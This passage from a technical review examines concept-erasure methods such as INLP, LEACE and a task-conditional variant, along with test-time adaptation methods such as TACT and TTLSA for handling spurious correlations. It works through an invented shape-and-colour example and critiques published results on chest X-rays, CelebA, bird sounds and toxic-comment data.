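Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that the first step, training a probe to predict the attribute, can already go wrong. They assume that the representation has separate entries for the task and the attribute, and that the attribute's entries alone can predict it perfectly. Even then, a max-margin probe uses the task entries if they help classify the examples closest to its decision boundary. This extends the geometric-skew argument of Nagarajan and colleagues to probes.

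Suppose a colour probe has weight 0.6 on shape and 0.8 on colour (invented numbers). Projecting out the probe's direction once changes the shape entry from s to 0.64s − 0.48c, where c is the colour entry, so a classifier that uses only the shape entry now depends on colour. Kumar and colleagues prove that INLP's first step either mixes the two kinds of feature in this way or damages the task features without affecting the attribute, and that later projections can't undo the damage. With enough further steps, INLP can reduce the whole representation to zero.

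To test this, they trained "clean" classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, which gave the classifiers no reason to use it. Erasing the attribute should then have had no effect. They ran INLP on four tasks with different correlations between attribute and label, keeping the classifiers frozen:

| Task | Attribute to erase | Accuracy after many INLP steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
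| Does a sentence contain a number word? (synthetic) | Sentence length | 50%, the level of chance, at every correlation |
| Does one sentence contradict another? (MultiNLI) | Negation words | Chance, unless attribute and label were unrelated |
| Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender | Below 60%, unless they were unrelated |
| Is a tweet's sentiment positive? | Author's race | Below 60%, unless they were unrelated |

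Stopping early didn't solve the problem. When the attribute and label matched in 80% of the synthetic task's examples, accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any erasure.

Adversarial training, which trains the network to keep a probe from predicting the attribute, reduced reliance on negation words in MultiNLI but did not remove it. It made no significant difference on the two Twitter tasks. It also caused a classifier that had not been using the attribute to start using it.

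These experiments don't test LEACE, which avoids probe errors because it doesn't train a probe. LEACE can still damage task features because it removes all covariance with the attribute, including the part that exists only because the task features and the attribute both correlate with the label.

### Erasing within each class

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this conflict is unavoidable for a two-valued label and a correlated two-valued attribute. If the average representation still differs between the classes, the representation can't have zero covariance with the attribute both overall and within each class. The overall covariance is the average covariance within classes plus a part due to the differences between them. This second part isn't zero when the average representation and the attribute's frequency both differ between the classes, so an eraser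 that makes the total zero must leave covariance within at least one class to cancel it.

In the running example, LEACE creates this covariance by mixing colour into the shape feature. He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which removes only the covariance within each class. Here it gives (s, 0.35s), which contains only shape. The table shows each version's covariance with colour.

| Images | LEACE: s − 0.35c | Task-conditional LEACE: s |
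| --- | --- | --- |
| Source, all | 0 | 0.35 |
| Source, within each class | −0.18 | 0 |
| Target, all | −0.75 | −0.40 |
| Target, within each class | −0.13 | 0 |

The task-conditional guarantee holds under this shift because shape and colour are independent given the label in both distributions. If a shift changed how shape and colour are related within a class, this guarantee could fail too.

He and colleagues tested both methods on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The attribute was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. A tube appears in 39% of the images with pneumothorax and about 1% of the others. The representations came from RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays.

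| AUC on new patients | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within each diagnosis, stronger of the linear and neural attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced the linear classifier's AUC most when a tube and pneumothorax appeared together. The AUC for distinguishing these images from those with neither fell from 0.95 to 0.61. For pneumothorax without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81.

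This is strong evidence that LEACE can harm label prediction when attribute and label are closely related, but it comes from a single clinical pair. On 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, most of them only weakly related, the advantage of the task-conditional version was small and did not pass the significance test He and colleagues had fixed in advance. They aimed to protect private information in shared data, so they did not test a target distribution where the correlation between attribute and label had changed.

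### Unreadable and unused

People often conflate three claims about erasure: that no linear classifier can predict the attribute from the representation, that no classifier of any kind can, and that the model doesn't use the attribute.

Nonlinear classifiers can still recover an attribute that has been hidden from linear ones. In the running example, LEACE's edited feature takes four values (0.65, 1.35, −0.65 and −1.35), one for each combination of shape and colour, so a nonlinear classifier can recover colour perfectly. After He and colleagues applied LEACE to the CelebA representations, linear classifiers had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55 for the erased attributes on new images, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks had 0.86 to 0.90.

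A probe may also read an attribute that the model doesn't use, because the last layer can give it no weight. Probing therefore can't show that a model uses an attribute. Amnesic probing instead erases the attribute and checks whether the model's performance drops. But a drop can be misleading, as Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers lost accuracy after INLP even though they had never used the attribute.

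More careful erasure makes this kind of test more reliable. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of the 2023 language model LLaMA 7B to remove linear information about parts of speech. The model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have inferred a much greater reliance on parts of speech.

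Even a linear last layer can still depend on the attribute after linear erasure. Zero covariance with the attribute only makes the layer's average score equal across groups, although Ravfogel and colleagues argue that a last layer retrained after INLP cannot take the attribute into account. In the running example, repainting an image with shape +1 from colour +1 to −1 raises the edited feature from 0.65 to 1.35, which raises the original last layer's probability for label +1 from 67% to 82%.

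Belrose and colleagues' results on predicting people's professions from short biographies show a similar problem. The measure of bias was the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession correctly. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158.

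In the running example, removing colour so thoroughly that no classifier can predict it from the representation would be the wrong goal, because shape predicts colour in the source data and would have to be removed too. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the label and attribute correlate and the representation is independent of the attribute overall, any score computed from the representation that predicts the label must still depend on the attribute within at least one class.

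Full erasure, the goal in some privacy applications, remains difficult. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls it largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) finds that earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees. One approach applies a fixed nonlinear transformation and then erases the attribute linearly from the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against linear classifiers applied after that transformation. Their method trains a series of encoders to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence on the attribute while preserving information about the task. They report a better trade-off between these two aims than earlier methods achieve.

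Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide an attribute from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could encode the attribute like an encrypted message, fully present but infeasible to find.

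## Removing non-causal directions at test time

LEACE and similar methods need source examples labelled with the attribute to erase. Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming (TACT; Liu et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses only unlabelled test inputs to find the directions to remove. It alters each input in ways that should affect only non-causal features, finds the directions in which the representation moves most, and removes them. It doesn't use the model's confidence, so it avoids the main weakness of entropy minimisation under spurious correlation. However, its results depend heavily on the choice of alterations.

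### Augmentation as an intervention

An augmentation is an automatic alteration of an input, such as rotating an image or changing its colours. Developers usually add altered copies to the training data so that the network learns to ignore the alteration. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes augmentations as interventions that change an input's style but not its content.

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give an exact condition for this to be true. In their model, the label causes some features of the input, h_y, and the domain (the place or conditions in which someone collected the data) causes the others, h_d. A hidden common cause links the domain to the label, so h_d predicts the label in the source data. A real intervention would break this link, for example by moving a cow to a desert before photographing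 it. An augmentation simulates the intervention if

augment(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(h_d′, h_y)

where f generates the input from its features and h_d′ is a new, random value of the non-causal features. In other words, altering the finished image has to give the same result as changing the scene beforehand.

Colored MNIST can meet this condition exactly, because repainting a finished digit gives the same image as choosing the new colour at the start. Tissue slides probably meet it only approximately, because a different dye may darken some parts of a cell more than others, which a uniform change of colour doesn't reproduce.

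Ilse and colleagues warn that the condition usually can't be checked in practice. An augmentation may miss some of the non-causal features or change some of the causal ones. They choose augmentations by training a classifier to identify the domain from altered images and picking the alterations that lower its accuracy most. This requires labelled data from several domains, and it doesn't test whether the causal features are preserved, so an augmentation that turned every image black would pass.

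### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Let z₀ be the representation of an input and z₁ to zₙ those of n altered copies. Their mean is

z̄ = (z₀ + z₁ + … + zₙ) / (n + 1)

and their covariance matrix, up to a constant, is

Σ = Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

For a vector e of length 1, eᵀΣe measures how much the projections zᵢ · e vary. The first principal component e₁ is the direction that maximizes this variation. The second does the same among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σ, in decreasing order of eigenvalue.

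The meaning of a principal component depends on which vectors are analysed. In the shape-and-colour example (the calculations are again original), shape and colour have equal variance and a correlation of 0.35 across the whole source dataset, so the first component is (1, 1)/√2, an equal mixture of the two. In the target, where the correlation is −0.40, the first component is (1, −1)/√2, which doesn't isolate colour either. But if someone makes randomly recoloured copies of a single image with shape +1, every copy is (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the first component is exactly the colour direction (0, 1).

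Research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data, has used PCA in opposite ways. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) keeps the components with the most variance across the training data, on the theory that the rest may mainly encode nuisances. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, remove high-variance directions because they found that the colour of unfamiliar marks, such as ink on photographs of skin, varied mainly along them. They used colour labels to find these directions. Variance across a dataset therefore doesn't show whether a direction is causal. TACT uses variance across augmented copies of one input, which is informative only if the augmentation leaves the causal features unchanged.

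### How TACT works

For each test input, TACT does the following:

1. Make n altered copies, and compute the representations of the input and its copies.
2. Run PCA on these n + 1 vectors and keep the first m components, e₁ to eₘ.
3. Trim the input's representation: ẑ = z − Σᵢ (z · eᵢ)eᵢ, summing over the m components.
4. Trim each class prototype in the same way: q̂ⱼ = qⱼ − Σᵢ (qⱼ · eᵢ)eᵢ.
5. Average the trimmed prototypes over the batch, and then over all batches so far. After batch b, the running average q̄ⱼ becomes ((b − 1)/b) · q̄ⱼ + (1/b) · (average for batch b).
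6. Predict the class with the largest ẑ · q̄ⱼ.

The method doesn't change the network or compute gradients. The removed directions can differ between inputs, which fits the account in *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) that altered copies of an image spread out along directions specific to that image. These directions are few because transformations such as rotation and brightness changes have few degrees of freedom.

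Trimming the prototypes in step 4 has no effect by itself. The trimmed representation has no component along the removed directions, so ẑ · q̂ⱼ equals ẑ · qⱼ. The trimming matters only because step 5 mixes in directions that TACT found for other inputs.

Suppose the first component is colour for 80% of images and shape for the other 20%, because the augmentation sometimes damages the shape. The averaged prototypes then give shape a weight of 0.88 and colour a weight of 0.35, instead of 1.10 and 1.73. With these weights, the prototypes would classify untrimmed representations by shape, with 75% accuracy in the target. But trimming has removed the shape from one image in five, leaving only colour, and averaging the prototypes can't restore it. If these images are a random selection, overall accuracy is 62%.

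### What the propositions establish

Liu and colleagues prove three propositions about when trimming helps. They assume that there are two classes and that the prototypes are trimmed using the input's own directions. Let Δq = q₊ − q₋. Component i contributes (z · eᵢ)(Δq · eᵢ) to the log-odds. Let A be the label y times the total contribution of the removed components, and let B be the same product for the remaining components. The original classifier is right when A + B > 0, and the trimmed one is right when B > 0.

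**Correcting an error.** The first proposition is that trimming corrects a wrong prediction if A < 0, B > 0 and |A| > |B|. Only B > 0 is needed. The original prediction is wrong, so A + B < 0, and if B is positive then A must be negative and larger in size. The proposition therefore means that trimming corrects a wrong prediction if the remaining components classify the input correctly on their own.

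**Preserving causal information.** The second proposition assumes a causal classifier that uses only causal features and is always right on the untrimmed representation. Let A′ and B′ be the corresponding sums computed with its weights. The classifier stays right after trimming if A′ = 0, if A′ < 0, or if 0 < A′ < A′ + B′. Since A′ + B′ is positive by assumption, these three cases together are equivalent to B′ > 0.

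The third proposition gives two cases in which a correct prediction stays correct. In the first, A ≤ 0, so B ≥ A + B > 0. In the second, A > 0, but the causal classifier is correct on the trimmed representation and the learned classifier agrees with it, so B is again positive.

The propositions are correct, but they nearly restate what it means for the trimmed classifier to be right. Checking that B > 0 requires the label y, which is part of B's definition. The propositions also don't explain why removing the directions that vary most across the copies should make B positive. Whether it does depends on the augmentation and the network. The propositions also leave out the averaging of prototypes, which contributes part of the gain in the experiments.

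Trimming changes accuracy by the share of predictions it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. If TACT removes exactly the colour direction in the running example, it corrects predictions for the 67.5% of target inputs where only shape matches the label and makes them wrong for the 2.5% where only colour does, so accuracy rises from 10% to 75%. In the source, it corrects 11.25% and makes 21.25% wrong, so accuracy falls from 85% to 75%.

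### Results on five datasets

Liu and colleagues tested TACT on four of the datasets described earlier and on Birdcalls, a set of 724 sound clips used to identify bird species. The recordings differ in microphone settings, background noise and the birds present. The network receives each clip as a spectrogram, an image of its frequencies over time. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for text and vision transformers for the other datasets.

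Liu and colleagues varied the augmentation by dataset. For Birdcalls, they randomly changed the spectrogram's colours to imitate different microphone settings, and for Camelyon17 they varied the stain. For CivilComments, they added the demographic sentences described earlier. They used AutoAugment and RandomAugment, two general-purpose collections of image alterations, for the two ImageNet datasets because these have no single known source of shift.

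The score is macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over species) for Birdcalls, worst-group accuracy for CivilComments, and ordinary accuracy for the others. The last column gives the best score among three other gradient-free methods, T3A, LAME and FOA. FOA adjusts an extra input to the network so that target representations match the statistics of the source.

| Dataset | No adaptation | TACT | Best other gradient-free method |
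| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birdcalls | 22.74 | 31.14 | 26.95 (FOA) |
| Camelyon17 | 62.31 | 70.17 | 69.96 (T3A) |
| CivilComments | 55.38 | 71.80 | 56.43 (T3A) |
| ImageNet-R | 41.83 | 43.59 | 41.78 (T3A) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 62.97 | 63.33 | 63.00 (LAME) |

The gains on Birdcalls and CivilComments are large compared with the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, TACT and T3A are effectively tied, since T3A's standard deviation was 1.98 points. The improvement on ImageNet-V2 is 36 more correct images out of 10,000.

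TACT worked almost as well with one image at a time (43.53% on ImageNet-R) as with batches of 64, which is a clear advantage over re-estimating normalisation statistics.

This method is much slower than the alternatives because it runs the network on every copy. Liu and colleagues found that it needed at least 128 copies to work well. On Birdcalls, it took 112 seconds and used 1,750 MB of memory with 128 copies, and took 324 seconds and used 5,398 MB with 512. T3A took 7.7 seconds and used 667 MB.

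### Where the gain comes from

An ablation, an experiment that tests parts of a method separately, shows the effect of trimming the representation and of averaging the trimmed prototypes.

| Version | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | CivilComments | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 22.74 | 62.31 | 55.38 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| Trimmed representation only | 25.91 | 69.43 | 67.84 | 43.21 | 63.24 |
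| Averaged trimmed prototypes only | 27.36 | 64.74 | 62.41 | 42.24 | 63.03 |
| Both | 31.14 | 70.17 | 71.80 | 43.59 | 63.33 |

Trimming the representation accounts for most of the gain on every dataset except Birdcalls, where averaging the prototypes alone did slightly better, possibly because the directions TACT finds for a single sound clip are noisy and pooling them over many clips helps more.

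The ablation doesn't include a control that removes the same number of random directions, which would show how much the choice of directions matters. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) includes this control for CLIP and similar networks, which represent images and text in a shared space. Removing random directions generally lowered accuracy, but it slightly improved accuracy for one network, SigLIP2.

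In the appendix, Liu and colleagues repeat the comparison with BERT and with a vision transformer that divides images into smaller patches.

| Dataset | No adaptation | TACT | Best other gradient-free method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birdcalls | 27.10 | 33.65 | 28.32 (T3A) |
| Camelyon17 | 65.37 | 72.85 | 72.72 (T3A) |
| CivilComments | 67.62 | 69.76 | 67.65 (LAME) |
| ImageNet-R | 44.06 | 45.59 | 47.53 (FOA) |
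| ImageNet-V2 | 69.57 | 69.71 | 69.69 or below |

With BERT instead of DistilBERT, TACT again improved every score, but the gain on CivilComments shrank from 16.4 points to 2.1 because BERT started much higher and ended slightly lower. The largest headline gain therefore depends strongly on the original model, and both models are small by current standards.

Training with the same augmentations can be as effective as removing directions afterwards. On Camelyon17, a network trained this way scored 74.09% without adaptation, above the 70.17% that TACT reached with an ordinary network. On Birdcalls it scored 29.86, and adding TACT raised this only to 30.57, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of 0.96. On CivilComments, TACT with ordinary training did better than training with augmentations (71.80% compared with 64.60%). A developer who can retrain the network should therefore try augmentation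 in training first, but TACT also works when only the trained network is available.

### The gradient-based variant

TACT-adapt uses TACT's predictions as pseudo-labels to update the network. Its loss is

L = (cross-entropy against TACT's predictions) + λ · (information maximisation loss)

The second term is the one from SHOT. The idea is that removing non-causal directions first should give better pseudo-labels.

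| Method | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | CivilComments | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TACT | 31.14 | 70.17 | 71.80 | 43.59 | 63.33 |
| TACT-adapt | 31.25 | 83.70 | 71.98 | 48.81 | 63.44 |
| SHOT | 26.82 | 80.28 | 13.93 | 48.79 | 63.32 |
| TAST | 26.08 | 83.01 | 56.56 | 41.09 | 62.84 |
| DeYO | 23.29 | 69.64 | – | 46.87 | 62.96 |

TACT-adapt has the highest score on every dataset, but some of its leads are small. On Camelyon17 it scored 83.70% (standard deviation 1.10), while TAST, which trains a small added module on pseudo-labels from similar inputs, scored 83.01% (standard deviation 1.42). With three runs each, this difference is not reliable. On ImageNet-R, SHOT reached almost the same accuracy as TACT-adapt, so most of TACT-adapt's improvement over plain TACT may come from ordinary adaptation rather than from better pseudo-labels.

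SHOT assumes that classes are equally common, but most comments in CivilComments are not toxic, which may explain why SHOT collapses to 13.93% on this dataset. TACT-adapt uses the same term without collapsing. TACT's pseudo-labels probably help prevent collapse, although Liu and colleagues also tuned λ.

### When the augmentation moves the wrong feature

TACT removes whatever varies most across the copies. Suppose an augmentation in the running example flips colour in 20% of copies and shape in 40%, independently. The variance of a feature that flips with probability p is 4p(1 − p), which gives 0.64 for colour and 0.96 for shape. TACT therefore removes shape. No prediction changes, and accuracy stays at 10%, because colour already determined every prediction.

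A direction's variance also depends on the scale at which the network stores each feature, which need not reflect how much the feature affects the prediction. Suppose an augmentation flips colour in half of the copies and shape in only 10%. The variances are 1 and 0.36, so TACT correctly removes colour. If the network instead stores shape as 2s and gives it half the weight, its predictions are the same, but the variance of shape rises to 1.44 and TACT removes shape instead of colour.

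The paper's own results include similar failures:

| Augmentation | Birdcalls | Camelyon17 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-V2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 22.74 | 62.31 | 41.83 | 62.97 |
| Colour or stain changes | 31.14 | 70.17 | 41.78 | 61.88 |
| AutoAugment | 27.61 | 72.04 (first component kept) | 43.29 | 63.33 |
| RandomAugment | 32.19 | 79.71 (first component kept) | 43.59 | 62.99 |

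On ImageNet-V2, colour changes probably removed a useful clue, as in the strawberry example.

The Camelyon17 results cast more doubt on the method's central assumption. With AutoAugment and RandomAugment, removing only the first component lowered accuracy, so Liu and colleagues kept it and removed components from the second onwards. They suggest that the first component may contain important causal features. If so, the direction of greatest variance was causal, the opposite of what TACT assumes. Yet with the first component kept, RandomAugment scored 79.71%, almost ten points more than the stain changes designed for the dataset. A user without labels would have no direct way to know that the first component should be kept.

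For CivilComments, TACT's augmentation draws on 80 sentences written by ChatGPT, 20 each for gender, sexuality, religion and race. The same demographic attributes define the groups used to measure worst-group accuracy. TACT was therefore given the non-causal feature in advance, unlike the other methods in the comparison. The 16-point gain is good evidence that removing a known attribute's directions can work without group labels, but not that TACT can discover an unknown attribute.

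Liu and colleagues chose every method's settings by their scores on labelled test data. They searched up to 128 combinations of n and m per augmentation for TACT, but only four learning rates for Tent. Picking the best of many settings by test score tends to overstate performance, which could matter for a gain as small as the one on ImageNet-V2. They say the most effective way to choose an augmentation is to test it on a small labelled sample of the target data, but pure test-time adaptation has no such sample.

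They also tried trimming only when the removed components account for a large enough share of the variance. On Birdcalls, this safeguard didn't improve on trimming every input. Thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% gave scores of 30.99, 31.03 and 28.03.

### When the directions overlap

Even with a perfect augmentation, removing colour can damage shape if the network encodes them in directions that aren't perpendicular. Suppose the representation is z = s·u + c·v, where u and v have length 1 and the angle between them is θ. Recolouring the image moves z only along v, so PCA finds v exactly. Removing it gives

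ẑ = s · (u − cos θ · v)

Colour is gone, but so is the part of shape that lies along v. If the original classifier still computes 1.10 s + 1.73 c on the untrimmed representation, its log-odds after trimming are

s · (1.10 − 1.73 cos θ)

| Angle between shape and colour | Log-odds after trimming | Accuracy in the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 1.10 s | 75% |
| 60° | 0.23 s | 75% |
| 45° | −0.13 s | 25% |

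At 60°, the classifier still follows shape, but the probability it gives its chosen label is 56% instead of 75%. Below about 51°, the sign reverses, so it predicts the opposite of what shape indicates. The trimmed representation still contains shape, so a new last layer trained on labelled data could use it, but TACT keeps the old weights. Someone who knew each image's colour could instead subtract c·v and leave s·u unchanged.

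Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in ordinary training makes causal and non-causal features perpendicular, but they take TACT's gains as a sign that PCA separates the two well enough in practice. They also tried independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions that don't have to be perpendicular, but assumes that the components don't follow a Gaussian distribution. It scored 25.53 on Birdcalls, better than no adaptation but well below PCA's 31.14.

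In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) independently test whether nuisance directions are safe to remove. They trained networks to identify eight types of blood cell and then applied 11 kinds of image damage at five severities. They subtracted each clean image's representation from that of its damaged version to measure how the damage moved it. They found the main directions of this movement on one set of images, removed them from the representations of another set, and kept the original last layer.

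In ordinarily trained networks, removing the damage from the representation lowered accuracy. About 61% of the variance the damage caused lay in the space spanned by the eight classes' average representations, which covers at most eight of the 512 dimensions. Removing the damage therefore also removed information about the cells.

The result changed when training penalized variation within each class along those class directions. Only 16.3% of the damage's variance then lay along them, and removing ten directions raised accuracy on damaged images from 60.9% to 69.3%. The penalty barely lowered accuracy on clean images.

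Kirti and Zylberberg removed one fixed set of directions from every image, whereas TACT finds new ones each time. The damage to their images also had no spurious correlation with the label, so their experiment is not a replication of TACT. They used a single architecture, with three training runs per condition. But the experiment shows that overlap can be severe enough for removal to do harm, even when the directions come from the actual shift rather than a guess about it. It also suggests a remedy for developers who control training.

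### Related methods

No independent replication of TACT appears to have been published. Several related methods have the same aim as TACT but find non-causal features, or correct for them, in other ways.

*FACTOR* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's outputs instead of removing directions. It is designed for object detectors, which find and name the objects in an image. It runs the frozen detector on the original image and on one copy with altered brightness, contrast, blur, noise, texture and weather, then compares the predicted classes for overlapping regions. The more a region's prediction changes, the more the method corrects its logits, using text descriptions of the attributes and classes to decide which classes to adjust.

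FACTOR needs only one extra pass through the network, while TACT needs at least 128 to work well. Its paper reports better results than earlier adaptation methods on two sets of artificially damaged images and one of foggy streets. But like TACT, FACTOR assumes that the alterations leave causal features intact. Blur and noise can hide an object as well as change its appearance, and a detector that becomes less certain because the object is hidden isn't relying on a spurious correlation.

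For networks such as CLIP, the direction to remove can be computed from text. *PRISM* (2025) uses a language model to name attributes that are likely to be spuriously associated with each class. Its simpler version encodes these names with CLIP's text encoder and projects the resulting directions out of the embeddings, while the full version learns a projection from generated descriptions of scenes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) splits the embeddings into 50 concepts and uses text descriptions to identify those that represent the background. Removing those concepts improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

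Neither approach needs an augmentation that changes only the background, which is hard to make for a photograph. But a person or a language model must still describe the non-causal feature correctly, and the network must encode that description and the image feature in similar directions.

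## Reweighting non-causal features instead of removing them

Removing colour from a representation also removes any information it still carries about the label. In the target of the shape-and-colour example, reversing the source's association between colour and label gives 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape alone. Learning this reversal is difficult without target labels.

### The accuracy cost of removal

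Removing non-causal features reduces accuracy when the causal features are noisy, as shape is in the example. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removal can also reduce accuracy when the causal features determine the label completely and are left intact. When a model has more parameters than training examples, the examples leave some of its predictions undetermined, and a spurious feature changes those predictions.

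The paper's smallest example has two causal features, z₁ and z₂. The value to predict is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Training finds the smallest weights that fit this example. Without s, z₁ gets a weight of 2 and z₂ gets 0. With s, z₁ and s each get a weight of 1, and z₂ again gets 0. Since s contains αz₂, the second model effectively gives z₂ a weight of α. The true weight is 2, so removing s increases the error on new data if α is between 0 and 4, and reduces it if α is below 0 or above 4.

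In general, removing a spurious feature hurts when the feature's relation to the label is similar in the directions the training data cover and the directions they don't. Removal can still hurt when the data are balanced so that the feature and the label are unrelated.

Khani and Liang also trained convolutional networks on three datasets, including CelebA, where the task was to predict whether a person wears lipstick and the spurious feature was earrings. Removing the spurious feature lowered average accuracy, though accuracy rose by 30% for some groups and fell by 7% for others. Removing hair colour from the CelebA model made it more sensitive to earrings. Removal can therefore do harm, but these results don't justify keeping a spurious feature unchanged, since changing its value at test time made the full models much less accurate.

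### Estimating the correlation from unlabelled inputs

In the shape-and-colour example, counting how often the two features agree is enough to find out how colour relates to the label in the target. (The calculations on this example are again original.) Suppose shape still matches the label 75% of the time, colour matches it with unknown probability b, and the two are independent given the label. They agree when both match the label or neither does, so

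share of images where they agree = 0.75b + 0.25(1 − b) = 0.25 + 0.5b

In the target they agree in 30% of images, so b must be 10%. The best target classifier is then

log-odds of +1 = 1.10 s − 2.20 c

The weight on colour is larger in magnitude than the weight on shape, as it was in the source classifier, but its sign is reversed. Accuracy is 90%, and the average loss is 0.28, compared with 0.56 for shape alone. The next table shows the same calculation for other targets.

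| Colour matches label | Shape and colour agree | Source classifier | Colour removed | Colour reweighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 30% | 10% | 75% | 90% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 70% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 70% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

When colour matches the label between 25% and 75% of the time, shape is the stronger clue, so reweighting colour predicts the same labels as removing it. Reweighting can still give better probabilities. At a 30% match rate, for example, it lowers the average loss from 0.56 to 0.50.

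### Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation

Sun and colleagues extend this idea to real images and text in a method called Test-Time Label-Shift Adaptation (TTLSA). As in their causal graph, they assume that p(x | y, z) is the same in source and target, where z is the nuisance factor, such as colour. Only the frequencies of the pairs (y, z) change. This is the ordinary label-shift assumption with the pair in place of the label, so the ordinary correction applies:

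p_target(y, z | x) ∝ p_source(y, z | x) · p_target(y, z) / p_source(y, z)

Adding up over z gives the probability of each label.

The developer trains a network on source data to predict the pair (y, z), which requires training examples labelled with both. If the two are strongly correlated, the network may learn the shortcut and neglect the causal feature. Sun and colleagues therefore use logit adjustment, which corrects for the frequency of each pair during training so that the network learns as if all pairs were equally common.

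The source frequencies come from counting. To estimate the target frequencies, TTLSA uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating quantities that depend on unobserved labels:

1. Start with the source frequencies as the estimate.
2. For each target input, use the formula and the current estimate to compute the probability of every pair. This is the expectation step.
3. Average these probabilities over the target inputs to get a new estimate. This is the maximisation step.
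4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate settles, then use it to predict the labels.

The procedure uses EM to find the frequencies that make the target inputs most probable. If the inputs contain enough information to tell the pairs apart, only one set of frequencies does this, so EM can't get stuck at a worse one.

In the running example, the initial estimate is that colour matches the label 85% of the time. The first round lowers this to 74%, which is just enough for shape to outweigh colour, and accuracy rises from 10% to 75%. The seventh round lowers the estimate to 24%. Colour then outweighs shape again, but now as evidence for the opposite label, and accuracy rises to 90%. Further rounds bring the estimate towards 10%.

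EM treats the network's probabilities as accurate, so they need to be calibrated: predictions made with 75% confidence should be right 75% of the time. Suppose the model treated shape as 90% reliable instead of 75%. From the same 30% agreement between shape and colour, EM would estimate that colour matches the label 25% of the time instead of 10%. The model's predictions would then follow shape, and it would lose the whole gain over removing colour.

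Sun and colleagues calibrate the network on held-out labelled source data by dividing all its logits by one learned number and adding a learned constant to each. Without this step, performance on CheXpert was lower and varied more between runs. The gap between TTLSA and a version given the true target frequencies also grew, which suggests calibration helps mainly by improving the EM estimate.

### Results across correlation strengths

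Sun and colleagues trained a network on a version of Colored MNIST with a strong association between colour and label. They then tested it on 21 targets, from complete association to complete reversal, and measured the AUC on each:

- The ordinary network got steadily worse as the target moved away from the source.
- Models designed to ignore colour performed about equally well on every target.
- TTLSA matched the colour-blind models when colour and label were unrelated, and did better the stronger the association was in either direction.

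TTLSA's curve is therefore U-shaped, like the accuracies in the table for the running example. Estimating the frequencies from 512 target images instead of 64 brought the results closer to those obtained with the true frequencies.

The results on CheXpert showed the same pattern. The task was to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the nuisance factor was the patient's sex. Sun and colleagues mostly used a linear classifier on representations from a network pretrained on other chest X-rays. Sex was easier to predict from these representations than effusion (AUC 0.973 versus 0.861), so the classifier could easily use it as a shortcut.

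Both experiments favour TTLSA because Sun and colleagues made the targets by mixing the same kinds of examples in different proportions, which guarantees that p(x | y, z) stays fixed, as the method assumes. The results show that the method works when this assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds between real hospitals, which may also differ in scanners or in how ill their patients are.

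### Average accuracy and the worst group

Sun and colleagues also tested four standard datasets without changing the test distribution. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Subsampling means training on an equal number of examples from each group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Subsampling | TTLSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
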